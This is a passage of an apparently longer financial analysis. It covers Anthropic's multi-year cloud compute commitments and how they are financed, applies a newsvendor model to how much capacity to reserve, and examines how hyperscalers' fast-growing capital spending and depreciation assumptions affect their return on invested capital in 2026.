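| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Microsoft's breach, or block by block for capacity it never delivers |
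| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice, after fixed periods ending in January and March 2027 |

Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft the minimum payment whether or not it uses the capacity. If it had used only $100 billion of Google's services by July 2033, it would owe Google roughly another $21 billion, subject to some adjustments. But the suppliers have to deliver the capacity before they can collect payment. Microsoft told investors in October that some of the chips it rents from other companies were arriving later than planned, Sean reports.

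The SpaceX agreements differ in that either side can end them early. Under the original terms from May 2026, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but after three months either side could leave on 90 days' notice. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said SpaceX had asked for the short term. The companies have since enlarged the deal to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. Either side can still leave on 90 days' notice, but the earliest date for giving notice is now January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other.

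At full delivery, SpaceX's capacity costs Anthropic about $37 billion a year, compared with about $34 billion a year for its Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimums combined, if each is spread evenly over its term. Anthropic can leave the SpaceX deal, its most expensive cloud arrangement, within months, but SpaceX can withdraw the capacity just as quickly.

### The size of the commitments

Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth $895.4 billion by the time of the amended filing. According to Sacra, $447.5 billion of this, about half, is due before 2031, including $69.8 billion in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. After those twelve months, the payments due before 2031 average about $116 billion a year. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

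Some of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments may never come due. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion is in contracts that can be terminated or depend on conditions, such as a supplier finding finance or a site. These contracts make up only $4.3 billion of the $69.8 billion due within a year. Anthropic expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under agreements with no fixed price, and leaves that amount out of the total.

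The split was similar in the first version of the prospectus, a week earlier. Tully counted seven contracts worth $630 billion and found that Anthropic could not cancel 70%, or $441 billion. The SpaceX agreements probably made up about two-thirds of the $189 billion that it could cancel.

Anthropic held $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before its November share sale. That is enough to pay the first year's bills even if its sales stop growing, but it will need higher revenue or more outside money to pay the later ones. Kahn reports that, to make its income more predictable, the company also offers large customers lower token prices if they sign multi-year contracts that they can't cancel and that set minimum payments.

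Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, reports that OpenAI expects to spend $750 billion on compute by 2030. An investor presentation from the same month put the figure at $856 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Both figures are press-reported projections. OpenAI has not published a list of signed contracts that adds up to either, though they are often called commitments.

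鲍 and 张 list some of the contracts behind the projection. OpenAI has agreed to spend $138 billion with Amazon over eight years and $250 billion with Microsoft, on a timetable neither company has published. It has also contracted for 6 gigawatts of capacity from Oracle, most of which is still in development.

The two companies' totals cover different things, but the amounts due by the end of 2030 can be roughly compared with sales. The payments Anthropic has contracted to make average about $105 billion a year, or 1.3 times its run-rate revenue at the end of October. If OpenAI's $750 billion covers the five years from 2026 to 2030, it averages $150 billion a year, or three times its run-rate revenue in November. Anthropic will presumably sign more contracts before 2031, which would narrow the gap between the two companies.

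### How much to order under uncertainty

Operations researchers call this kind of choice the newsvendor problem, after a newspaper seller who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one.

Suppose a developer can reserve a unit of capacity early for $1 and earn $2 from it if customers use it. If the developer reserves too little, it can still rent more at the last minute for $1.50. Each unit it is short then costs an extra 50 cents, while each unit it reserves but doesn't use wastes $1.

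To find the best order, consider adding one more unit. It saves 50 cents if demand turns out to be higher than the order, and it loses $1 if demand turns out to be lower. Let F be the probability that demand is lower. The extra unit is worth adding as long as

0.5 × (1 − F) > 1 × F

The two sides are equal when F is one-third, so the best order covers demand up to its 33rd percentile, the level that demand stays below one time in three.

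If the developer can't buy capacity late, each unit of shortage costs it the full $1 of profit on that sale. Each excess unit also costs $1, so the best order is the median of demand, the level that demand is as likely to exceed as to fall short of.

Fennick, the invented developer, expects next year's demand to be between 50 and 200 units, with every level equally likely. The 33rd percentile is 100 units and the median is 125. Each unit costs $1 million to reserve. The table shows Fennick's expected profit.

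| Units reserved | Average profit if late capacity costs $1.5 million | Average profit if there is no late capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $87.5 million | $50.0 million |
| 75 | $96.9 million | $70.8 million |
| 100 | $100.0 million | $83.3 million |
| 125 | $96.9 million | $87.5 million |
| 150 | $87.5 million | $83.3 million |
| 200 | $50.0 million | $50.0 million |

Reserving 25 units more or fewer than the best amount costs Fennick only about $3 million if late capacity is available and about $4 million if it isn't. Reserving the minimum is a modest mistake and reserving the maximum a serious one if late capacity is available, but the two are equally bad if it isn't.

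If late capacity costs m dollars per unit, the best order covers demand up to the percentile 1 − 1/m. The price customers pay doesn't affect this order, because the developer makes the sale either way and only pays higher rent in a shortage. Revenue matters only when late capacity is unavailable or costs more than the sale brings in, in which case m is the revenue per unit.

How much capacity a high-margin developer should reserve depends heavily on whether it expects to find spare capacity later. Downing's estimate implied that Anthropic earned at least $5.40 per dollar of serving compute in the first half of 2026. If the next unit earned as much as the average one and no late capacity were available, the best order would cover demand up to about the 81st percentile. If late capacity were available at $1.50 for compute that costs $1 in advance, it would cover demand only up to the 33rd.

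### What the simple model omits

A shortage can cost more than the price of late capacity, and an excess can cost less than $1. In the table, only one assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption | Cost of a unit short | Cost of a unit too many | Best order covers demand up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | $0.50 | $1.00 | 33rd percentile |
| Each unit short also loses $1 of future profit from customers who leave | $1.50 | $1.00 | 60th percentile |
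| Spare chips are worth 60 cents a unit for research or resale | $0.50 | $0.40 | 56th percentile |
| The developer can leave after paying a quarter of the cost | $0.50 | $0.25 | 67th percentile |

All three changes favour a larger order. Research probably matters most, because developers always have experiments waiting for chips, although some of those experiments would be worth less than the rent. The last row resembles the SpaceX agreements after their fixed periods end, when Anthropic could stop paying after 90 days.

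Developers can rely less on reselling spare capacity because their rivals may have spare capacity at the same time. SpaceX told the US securities regulator that if Anthropic left, SpaceX could easily find other customers because AI computing was in short supply. That was plausible in June 2026. But if Anthropic left because demand for AI had fallen everywhere, other developers would have spare chips too, and the resale price would collapse just when Anthropic needed to sell. Buying capacity late is also risky, because when demand jumps for everyone, all the developers look for capacity at once, so its price rises or it runs out.

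Competition can also lead developers to order more. Capacity that one developer reserves is unavailable to the others, and a developer that uses spare chips to build a better model may take its competitors' customers. Demand then depends partly on the size of the order, whereas in the newsvendor model it is independent of the order.

The model's largest omission is the risk of running out of money, which is a reason to commit to less capacity. The model averages over good and bad outcomes, as if a developer could make the same bet many times, but a developer that runs out of money can't bet again. Suppose a developer has $20 billion in revenue, expects that to triple next year, and reserves $40 billion of compute for that year. If the growth arrives a year late, the developer owes $40 billion against $20 billion of revenue, before paying its employees. Its survival then depends on its cash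 and its investors' patience, even if revenue does triple the year after.

### Caution and early buying in 2026

Amodei argued publicly for caution. At a conference in December 2025, he said that some developers were "YOLO-ing", meaning taking reckless risks. In his February 2026 interview with Patel, he said that Anthropic was spending somewhat less than some competitors, and that he had the impression some of them had not "written down the spreadsheet". Kim quotes both remarks in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* and concludes that Amodei was probably wrong.

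Kim's evidence was a memo that OpenAI sent to its investors in the spring of 2026, with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". OpenAI said it had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity in 2025 and estimated that Anthropic had 1.4. It planned to have 30 gigawatts by 2030, and expected Anthropic to reach 7 or 8 by the end of 2027. OpenAI argued that the company with more capacity would pull ahead, because a shortage of compute limits which products a developer can offer and how many people it can serve.

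Anthropic ran short of compute and hurried to sign new contracts after demand for its coding and office products took it by surprise, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. Customers had outages, and the company rented expensive short-term capacity.

The late capacity cost Anthropic about as much as the simple model assumes. If the premium was the 40% to 50% calculated earlier, short-term compute cost it an extra $1.4 billion to $1.7 billion in the third quarter, or 8% to 10% of revenue, which it could afford. During the earlier outages, by contrast, Anthropic evidently couldn't find enough capacity, and nobody outside the company knows how much business it lost.

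OpenAI's experience does not support its memo very well. By its own figures, OpenAI had about a third more capacity than Anthropic in 2025, but its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $10.0 billion, compared with Anthropic's $17.0 billion, and by November OpenAI's run rate was well below plan. Extra capacity lets a developer meet demand for its models but doesn't create that demand.

But OpenAI's shortfall in revenue does not prove that it had idle chips. 鲍 and 张 report that in September, while OpenAI's run rate was still rising, an unnamed person familiar with its figures said the company was very short of compute. Free users and researchers could have been using the compute that paying customers did not. Revenue then stayed flat in October and November, and OpenAI has not said how busy its servers were.

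One year's results can't show whether a developer ordered the right amount of capacity. A developer that follows the basic model exactly will run short two times in three, so Anthropic's shortage doesn't show that its order was too small. A 20% miss doesn't show that OpenAI's order was too large, either. In the basic model, reserving 20 units too many costs more than reserving 20 too few. If demand is 80 units, a developer that reserves 100 makes a profit of 60, while one that reserves 60 and rents the other 20 late makes 70.

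Amodei's caution also applied mostly to orders that Anthropic placed before 2026. Anthropic signed its long-term contracts with Google and Amazon in March and April, and it kept enlarging the SpaceX deal until October. By then it could see demand growing. Anthropic had lost customers' goodwill and paid a premium for late capacity by waiting, but it made its largest commitments with much better information. This worked because suppliers still had capacity to sell in 2026, which a developer can't count on every year.

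### Who finances the capacity

Large cloud companies such as Amazon and Google build much of the capacity with their own cash and borrowing. Smaller providers depend more on outside money. 鲍 and 张 report that Oracle plans to raise about $40 billion by borrowing and selling shares, and that CoreWeave relies on debt, share sales and advance payments from customers.

Some of the capacity belongs to companies that exist only to own it. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes two arrangements of this kind behind Anthropic's data centres. The first is the company mentioned earlier that buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. Investors led by funds managed by the investment firm Apollo agreed to lend the company $34.5 billion, released in about 16 stages as the machines arrive. Anthropic's rent over a five-year lease repays the loans.

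Broadcom, which earns money when customers deploy Google's chips, guarantees most of the debt.

| Loan | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior, A1 | $6.0 billion | 1 percentage point above US government debt | Yes |
| Senior, A2 | $24.0 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| Junior, B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

The interest rates on the A2 and B loans differ by 2.75 percentage points. Part of that gap compensates junior lenders for being repaid after senior lenders, so Broadcom's guarantee could be worth at most the full gap, which is $660 million of interest a year on $24 billion.

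In the second arrangement, separate companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity across five sites. Fluidstack, a company that rents out AI computing, will lease the buildings and supply the space to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. At TeraWulf's Lake Mariner site, Google received the right to buy TeraWulf shares in return.

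Epoch AI concludes that a lack of finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing growth, since lenders provided nearly $50 billion for a plan that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. This is good evidence that money was available, but weaker evidence that lenders were confident in Anthropic, because Broadcom guaranteed 87% of the loans for the chips. The terms of the other 13% are the clearest sign of what lenders would charge if they relied only on Anthropic and the machines.

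Broadcom also offers Anthropic credit directly. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an agreement that lets Anthropic pay up to $42 billion of rent on Broadcom equipment with notes, which are written promises to pay later. The notes carry 9% interest, close to the 8.5% on the junior loans. The interest is added to the debt every quarter, so $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to about $1.56 billion in five years. Anthropic can therefore take delivery of chips before it has the cash to pay for them, but it will owe the rent plus interest even if its growth disappoints.

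### Who loses if demand falls short

If Anthropic's customers use less capacity than it has committed to pay for, its shareholders lose first. The company still has to pay for the unused capacity, which reduces its cash, and it may have to sell new shares at a low price to raise more. Its suppliers and their lenders lose little as long as it can pay.

If Anthropic stopped paying, the losses would depend on what its machines were worth to someone else. If the entire $34.5 billion of chip loans were outstanding and Broadcom sold the machines instead of taking over the lease, the losses, excluding unpaid interest, would be as follows.

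| Sale price of the machines | Junior lenders lose | Broadcom pays | Senior lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $32 billion | $2.5 billion | 0 | 0 |
| $17 billion | $4.5 billion | $13 billion | 0 |
| 0 | $4.5 billion | $29 billion | $1 billion |

The last column is not zero in the worst case because Broadcom's guarantee is reportedly capped at $29 billion. In practice the amounts should be smaller, since lenders release the money gradually and Anthropic repays some of it along the way. The machines could still sell for a low price, because they would probably come up for sale when demand for AI was weak, and newer chips would have made them less valuable.

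The cloud providers would have a legal claim to their minimum payments, but they could recover little from a company without money. They would also have unused data centre capacity to fill. The harm would depend on the size of the supplier. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the yearly value of Anthropic's commitments with each supplier's revenue.

| Supplier | Anthropic's yearly commitment as a share of the supplier's revenue |
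|---|---|
| Nscale (data centres) | About 2,300% |
| SpaceX | 63% |
| Akamai (internet services) | 39% |
| Broadcom | 39% |
| Alphabet | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 2.1% |
| Amazon | 1.5% |

If Anthropic stopped paying for cloud capacity, Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon could absorb the loss, but Nscale would lose almost all of the business it is building for. SpaceX got 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 from one customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. It could lose that customer in the first half of 2027 without Anthropic breaking any contract.

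### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Amazon has much more at stake as a shareholder in Anthropic than as its supplier. It valued its holding at $238.7 billion at the end of September, more than twice the minimum of $110 billion that Anthropic has promised to spend with it.

Other suppliers have also invested in Anthropic. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) lists investments of up to $5 billion from Microsoft and up to $10 billion from Nvidia. Anthropic announced that the memory makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix joined a funding round in May 2026.

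OpenAI raises money in the same way. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment in February 2026, including $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from Nvidia. Nvidia's $30 billion replaced a letter of intent for $100 billion, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). In August, Bloomberg reported that Nvidia would also back the first phase of OpenAI's Ohio site with as much as $105 billion.

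Some of the money that suppliers invest comes back to them as sales, which makes demand for computing look stronger.

| Supplier and developer | Supplier's recent investment, including conditional offers | Developer's spending commitment | Investment as a share of the commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Anthropic | $30 billion | $121.3 billion | 25% |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $20 billion | $110.0 billion | 18% |
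| Amazon and OpenAI | $50 billion | $138 billion | 36% |

Even if developers sent back every dollar they received from their suppliers, they would still have to find most of the money for their supplier payments elsewhere. These payments are real costs, and paying customers already cover a large part of Anthropic's.

The conditions on this money could matter more than the amount. Anthropic has received $10 billion of Google's $30 billion. It can ask for the other $20 billion until December 2030, but Google can defer part of that if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Anthropic says it has exceeded those targets so far. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion more in stages as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. If Anthropic's sales fell short, it would still owe Google minimum payments for cloud services, and Google could hold back some of the money that would help to pay them.

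## How the timing of capital spending lowers return on invested capital

Cloud providers pay for data centres within a year or two and earn revenue from them over the next five or more. While their spending grows quickly, much of what they own is too new to have earned anything. Their return on invested capital (ROIC) therefore falls, even if every data centre eventually turns a profit.

### The same investment at two speeds

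Suppose a cloud provider spends $100 on machines and earns nothing from them in the first year, while it installs them. For the next five years, customers pay $35 a year more than the machines cost to run. The provider depreciates the $100 evenly over those five years, so each year it records $20 of depreciation and $15 of profit. The example ignores tax and counts capital at the end of each year.

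The internal rate of return is the yearly interest rate at which a savings account would produce the same payments as the investment. Here it is about 22%, counted from the end of the year in which the provider spends the money, a return few companies would turn down.

If the provider spends $100 every year, it always has machines from five earlier years in use. Together they bring in $175 of cash a year, which leaves a profit of $75 after $100 of depreciation. The provider's capital is $300, made up of $100 for the new machines and $80, $60, $40 and $20 for the older ones.

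Now suppose the provider doubles its spending every year, so this year's $100 follows $50 last year, $25 the year before, and so on. The machines in use cost $96.90 in total, which is less than the provider spent this year on machines that earn nothing yet.

| Per $100 spent this year | Constant spending | Spending doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | $175 | $33.90 |
| Depreciation | $100 | $19.40 |
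| Operating profit | $75 | $14.50 |
| Capital at year end | $300 | $161.30 |
| ROIC | 25% | 9% |
| Free cash flow | +$75 | −$66 |

The machines cost and earn the same in both columns. Only the growth of spending differs, and it cuts ROIC by almost two-thirds.

The effect reverses when spending stops growing. If the provider holds its spending at $100 a year after many years of doubling, ROIC rises from 9% to 13% in the first year, 16% in the second and 25% in the fifth. Free cash flow is still −$32 in the first year, about zero in the second and +$31 in the third. A hyperscaler that expects high returns can therefore reasonably accept several years of low ROIC and negative free cash flow, provided it can pay its bills until growth slows.

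### Telling delay from failure

Weak demand also produces a low ROIC. Suppose customers pay only $22 a year more than the machines cost to run. Over five years the provider gets back $110 on its $100 and reports an operating profit of $2 a year, but its internal rate of return is only about 3%. That is less than the 4.80% average interest rate on the dollar notes that Alphabet (2026) issued in the first quarter, according to its second-quarter filing. A company that borrowed at 4.80% to buy these machines would lose money despite the operating profit.

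| | Sound demand ($35 a year) | Weak demand ($22 a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Internal rate of return | 22% | 3% |
| ROIC, constant spending | 25% | 3.3% |
| ROIC, spending grows 50% a year | 13% | 1.8% |
| ROIC, spending doubles every year | 9% | 1.2% |
| Free cash flow, constant spending | +$75 | +$10 |
| Free cash flow, spending doubles every year | −$66 | −$79 |

Free cash flow is a poor guide to returns during a spending boom. When spending is constant, the good investment produces $65 more cash than the bad one for each $100 spent. When spending is doubling, the difference is only $13, because this year's purchases exceed everything the older machines bring in.

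ROIC separates the two cases better, but only if the reader knows how fast spending is growing and when the machines start bringing in revenue. A ROIC of 9% could come from a provider that doubles its spending on machines with a 22% return, or from one with constant spending on machines that bring in $25.40 a year, a return of about 8.5%. A ROIC of 3.3% could come from weak demand with constant spending, or from sound demand with spending that grows nearly fivefold every year.

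Outsiders can see the growth of spending and allow for it, but they usually can't see what each year's machines earn, and the total also includes the hyperscalers' older businesses, such as advertising and online shopping. A rising ROIC doesn't show that an investment is strong, because when spending levels off after years of doubling, ROIC rises for the weak investment too, from 1.2% to 3.3% over five years.

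### Assets under construction

Accountants record money spent on an unfinished data centre as an asset under construction, which counts as invested capital from the day the company spends the money. The company does not depreciate the asset until the data centre is ready for use, and it can usually add the interest on construction loans to the asset's cost instead of deducting it from profit. An unfinished data centre therefore lowers return on invested capital but has almost no effect on profit.

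Suppose a company earns $50 a year from an older business that uses $200 of capital. It spends $100 a year for three years on a data centre, which opens in the fourth year, and depreciates it over five years. The table shows three possible outcomes for the fourth year.

| Year | Operating profit | Capital | ROIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before construction | $50 | $200 | 25% |
| 1 | $50 | $300 | 17% |
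| 2 | $50 | $400 | 13% |
| 3 | $50 | $500 | 10% |
| 4, if the data centre brings in $105 | $95 | $440 | 22% |
| 4, if it brings in $66 | $56 | $440 | 13% |
| 4, if it has no customers | −$10 | $440 | −2% |

Profit is $50 in each of the first three years whether the data centre later succeeds or fails, because the $60 of yearly depreciation and any customer revenue start only in the fourth year.

Construction delays reduce ROIC more than they harm the investment itself. If the machines in the first example take one more year to start earning, the provider that doubles its spending reports a ROIC of 4% instead of 9%, but its investment still returns nearly 16% a year. A provider whose machines started on time but earned about $27 a year instead of $35 would also report a ROIC of 4%, and its investment would return 10.5% a year.

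A great deal of hardware waits in this way, since chip makers have sold more computing power than is in operation.

The cost of rented capacity reduces profit as soon as a company starts using it. S&P Global (2026) reports that Alphabet warned in July of modest pressure on its third-quarter operating margin, because it was renting costlier capacity from other cloud companies until it had enough of its own. If Alphabet had been able to build that capacity instead, the construction cost would not have reduced its margin that quarter.

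A data-centre lease doesn't count as capital until it begins, which can be well after the company signs it. At the end of June, Alphabet had signed $85.2 billion of leases that had not yet begun, mostly for data centres. By the end of September, its unstarted data-centre and energy leases came to $130.5 billion, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). Alphabet had also agreed to $924.4 billion of purchases. These obligations will add to capital or expenses over the coming years, but today's ROIC includes almost none of them.

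### How long AI chips stay useful

Once machines enter service, profit depends heavily on the useful life their owner assumes. The table uses the $100 of machines that bring in $35 a year.

| Assumed life | Yearly depreciation | Yearly profit | Internal rate of return if the machines really last that long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $16.70 | $18.30 | 26% |
| 5 years | $20.00 | $15.00 | 22% |
| 3 years | $33.30 | $1.70 | 2.5% |

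Shortening the assumed life of the machines from six years to three cuts yearly profit by about 91% but does not affect cash. However, if the machines actually stop earning after three years, the provider gets back only $105 on the $100 it spent, whatever life it assumed.

Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, argued on X in November 2025 that the largest AI spenders depreciate their computing equipment over too many years. Nvidia releases a new generation of chips every year or two, and Burry thought companies should not depreciate equipment with a product cycle of two to three years over a longer period. He estimated that the companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

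Owners reply that older chips move to less demanding work, especially inference with smaller models. Amin Vahdat, who leads Google's work on AI infrastructure, said in November 2025 that Google's seven- and eight-year-old AI chips were fully used. Michael Intrator, chief executive of CoreWeave, said the same month that CoreWeave had rented out a batch of Nvidia H100 chips again at 95% of the original price when their contract ended.

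These replies are good evidence that chips stay in use for longer than two or three years, but weaker evidence about profit, because an old chip can be busy and still earn much less than it did when new. Suppose the $100 of machines bring in $35 in their first year of use, then $30, $24, $18, $12 and $6. The machines are in use for all six years, as the owners say, but the internal rate of return is only 9%. With depreciation of $16.70 a year, the accounts show a profit of $18.30 in the first year and a loss of $10.70 in the last.

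Rental prices also reflect the current shortage of computing power. An owner can charge nearly the original rent for an old chip as long as customers can't get enough new ones. If supply catches up, the rent will fall towards what the old chip is worth compared with a new one that does more work with the same electricity. That would happen soonest in buildings with a fixed power supply.

The companies disagree about how long servers last. In 2023 Alphabet raised the assumed life of its servers from four years to six, a change Microsoft had made a few months earlier. Amazon moved from five years to six at the start of 2024, but in January 2025 it went back to five for some of its servers and networking equipment, citing the faster development of AI. That same month Meta raised the life of most of its servers to five and a half years, which it expected to reduce its 2025 depreciation by $2.9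 billion. Alphabet still used six years as of October 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes the company as saying that servers and networking equipment generally last six years and data centres seven to 40.

Those assets made up about 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter, or roughly $33 billion. If Alphabet bought that much every quarter for three years, yearly depreciation would reach about $67 billion with a six-year life and $134 billion with a three-year life. The difference equals about 40% of Alphabet's annualized third-quarter operating profit.

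Fast growth also hides a wrong assumption about the useful life of machines. Suppose a provider doubles its spending every year and assumes its machines will last six years, but has to write off each one after three. For each $100 it spends, it reports a yearly profit of about $9.80, even after the write-offs. If it had assumed three years from the start, it would report about $1.50. The difference arises because the provider writes off few old machines compared with the number of newer ones, on which it still records too little depreciation. The error would become obvious only when growth slowed.

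### The hyperscalers in the third quarter of 2026

Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta was just over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, by Fitzgerald's count. The figures below are the companies' own and are unaudited. The cash flow figures come from 刘 (2026), *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, a comparison of the results in a Chinese business newspaper.

| Q3 2026 | Capital spending | Growth on a year earlier | Free cash flow | Cloud revenue | Cloud growth on a year earlier |
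|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | 118% | −$33.5 billion | $46.0 billion | 39% |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | 114% | −$9.1 billion | $30.7 billion | 103% |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | 30% | +$18.6 billion | $33.2 billion | 48% |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | 80% | −$2.1 billion | – | – |

The total depends slightly on definitions. Fitzgerald's figure for Amazon includes equipment obtained through finance leases, which work much like buying on credit. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026) gives $75.9 billion for Amazon, which brings the total to about $207 billion. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) gives the same total and compares it with $113 billion a year earlier.

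Together the four companies spent about $26 billion more cash than their operations brought in. Over the previous twelve months they still had a surplus of $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

Amazon's figures are the closest to the doubling example. Amazon (2026) reports that its operating cash flow rose 29% to $168.3 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, while its purchases of property and equipment, after sales and incentives, rose from about $116 billion to $211 billion. Free cash flow therefore fell from $14.8 billion to −$42.4 billion. It had been $47.7 billion in the twelve months to September 2024, as Amazon reported at the time. Operating cash flow rose in both years, but spending on property and equipment grew much faster.

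Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, says that customers take new capacity almost as fast as Amazon installs it (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). If so, its new machines spend little time idle, and its cash flow is low mostly because of timing. Profits at its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), are consistent with this, having risen from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion, faster than its sales. But this doesn't confirm Jassy's claim about the newest machines, because AWS profits come mostly from older ones.

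Alphabet's quarterly free cash flow of −$9.1 billion overstates the effect of its AI spending. The company paid a $5.2 billion European fine that quarter, and *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it also added $3.2 billion to its inventory, most of which appears to be AI chip systems for sale to customers. Without those two items, free cash flow would have been about −$0.7 billion.

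Google Cloud's 103% growth is also hard to compare with its rivals' because it includes sales of chip systems. Google books much of a system's price on delivery, whereas AWS and Microsoft's Azure earn most of their money from customers who rent computing and may keep paying for years. Google Cloud's profit rose even faster than its sales, from $3.59 billion to $11.12 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

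Some of Alphabet's profit reflects the lag between capital spending and depreciation. Its capital spending grew 114%, while its depreciation grew only 49%, to $8.4 billion. If depreciation had grown as fast as spending, it would have been $12 billion, and operating profit would have been about 9% lower. Alphabet spent 6.1 times as much on capital as it recorded in depreciation. The ratio is 5.2 in the doubling example and 1 with constant spending. Buildings, which depreciate slowly, raise Alphabet's ratio, but much of the gap between spending and depreciation is cost that Alphabet has yet to deduct from its profits.

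Microsoft had positive free cash flow partly because its spending grew more slowly and partly because of a delay. 刘 reports that Microsoft spent $45.2 billion instead of the planned amount of about $50 billion because some computing capacity from outside suppliers arrived late. 陆 (2026), in *微软最新财报出炉*, reports that Microsoft expects to spend more than $50 billion in the next quarter.

Microsoft has also shifted its spending toward short-lived assets such as chips. These made up about 75% of the quarter's spending, up from 50% a year earlier, according to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026). Chips can start earning sooner than buildings, but they also lose their value sooner. If chips last six years and buildings 20, the quarter's spending will add about $6.2 billion to yearly depreciation, compared with $4.9 billion under the earlier mix.

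Meta has no large cloud business, so its AI spending has to pay off mainly through advertising and its own products. Excluding a legal settlement, its operating profit rose 11% from a year earlier, from $20.5 billion to $22.9 billion, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). That is much less than the 80% rise in its capital spending. Meta is also keeping some capacity out of its capital spending for now. Fitzgerald notes that it owns only 20% of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that will cost about $41 billion, and will start paying rent on them in 2028 and 2029.

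Forecasters expect the shortage of cash to last. S&P Global Ratings, a credit-rating agency, expects free cash flow for a group that also includes Oracle and SpaceX to be negative in 2026 and 2027 and to recover by 2029, 刘 reports. An analyst at Arete Research, a firm that studies technology shares, projected that the four companies would spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, $600 billion more than their businesses generate, according to *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026). That projection already looks low. The companies plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, and Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027, which would bring the total to nearly $1.8 trillion by the end of that year.

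### ROIC at Amazon and Alphabet

The companies don't publish return on invested capital (ROIC), so the figures below are estimates. They assume a 20% tax rate and multiply quarterly operating profit by four to get an annual figure.

| | Operating profit, yearly rate | Capital (estimated except Amazon 2024) | ROIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2024 | $68.6 billion | $253 billion | 22% |
| Amazon, 2025 | $80.0 billion | $340 billion | 19% |
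| Amazon, Q3 2026 | $112.4 billion | $470 billion | 19% |
| Alphabet, Q3 2025 | $125 billion | $400 billion | 25% |
| Alphabet, Q3 2026 | $162 billion | $590 billion | 22% |

For Amazon, capital means property and equipment, which stood at $252.7 billion in its audited accounts for 2024. The later figures add net purchases of about $128 billion in 2025 and $170 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and subtract depreciation at 16% of the opening value a year. Annual profits come from Amazon's results for 2025. The estimate leaves out leased buildings and warehouse inventory, so it overstates ROIC in every row.

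For Alphabet, capital means total assets minus cash and financial investments, which have grown a lot as companies such as SpaceX and Anthropic rose in value. At the end of 2025, Alphabet had $595 billion of assets, including $196 billion of cash and investments. By September its total assets were $1,003 billion. Cash and investments were $388 billion in June and probably about $410 billion in September, after Alphabet sold notes and shares. The first Alphabet row slightly understates the earlier ROIC because it divides profit from the third quarter of 2025 by capital at the end of that year, and because a $3.5 billion European fine reduced that quarter's profit. The real decline was therefore probably larger than three percentage points.

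Amazon's ROIC fell in 2025 and then stayed level in 2026 because its profits grew about as fast as its capital. AWS, its cloud division, accounted for $6.4 billion of the $10.7 billion increase in quarterly operating profit, and most of the rest came from Amazon's North American shops and advertising.

These declines are much smaller than the fall from 25% to 9% in the example, mostly because both companies have large older businesses whose profits don't depend on new data centres. The return on Alphabet's added capital better reflects recent spending. Its capital rose by about $190 billion and its annual after-tax profit by about $30 billion, or 16 cents for each added dollar. That is respectable given that many of the new assets are not yet earning. But some of the added profit came from advertising, and little of the cost of the newest chips has been deducted from profit so far. 鲍 reports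 that Amazon's management expects a strong return on invested capital in the long term. The figures so far are compatible with that, but they would look much the same if demand were going to weaken next year.

### Developers that rent their chips

A developer that rents computing records only the rent, so the lower ROIC appears in the provider's accounts. If customers come late, the developer reports an operating loss immediately, whereas a developer that owns its hardware would see the effect first in ROIC and cash flow.

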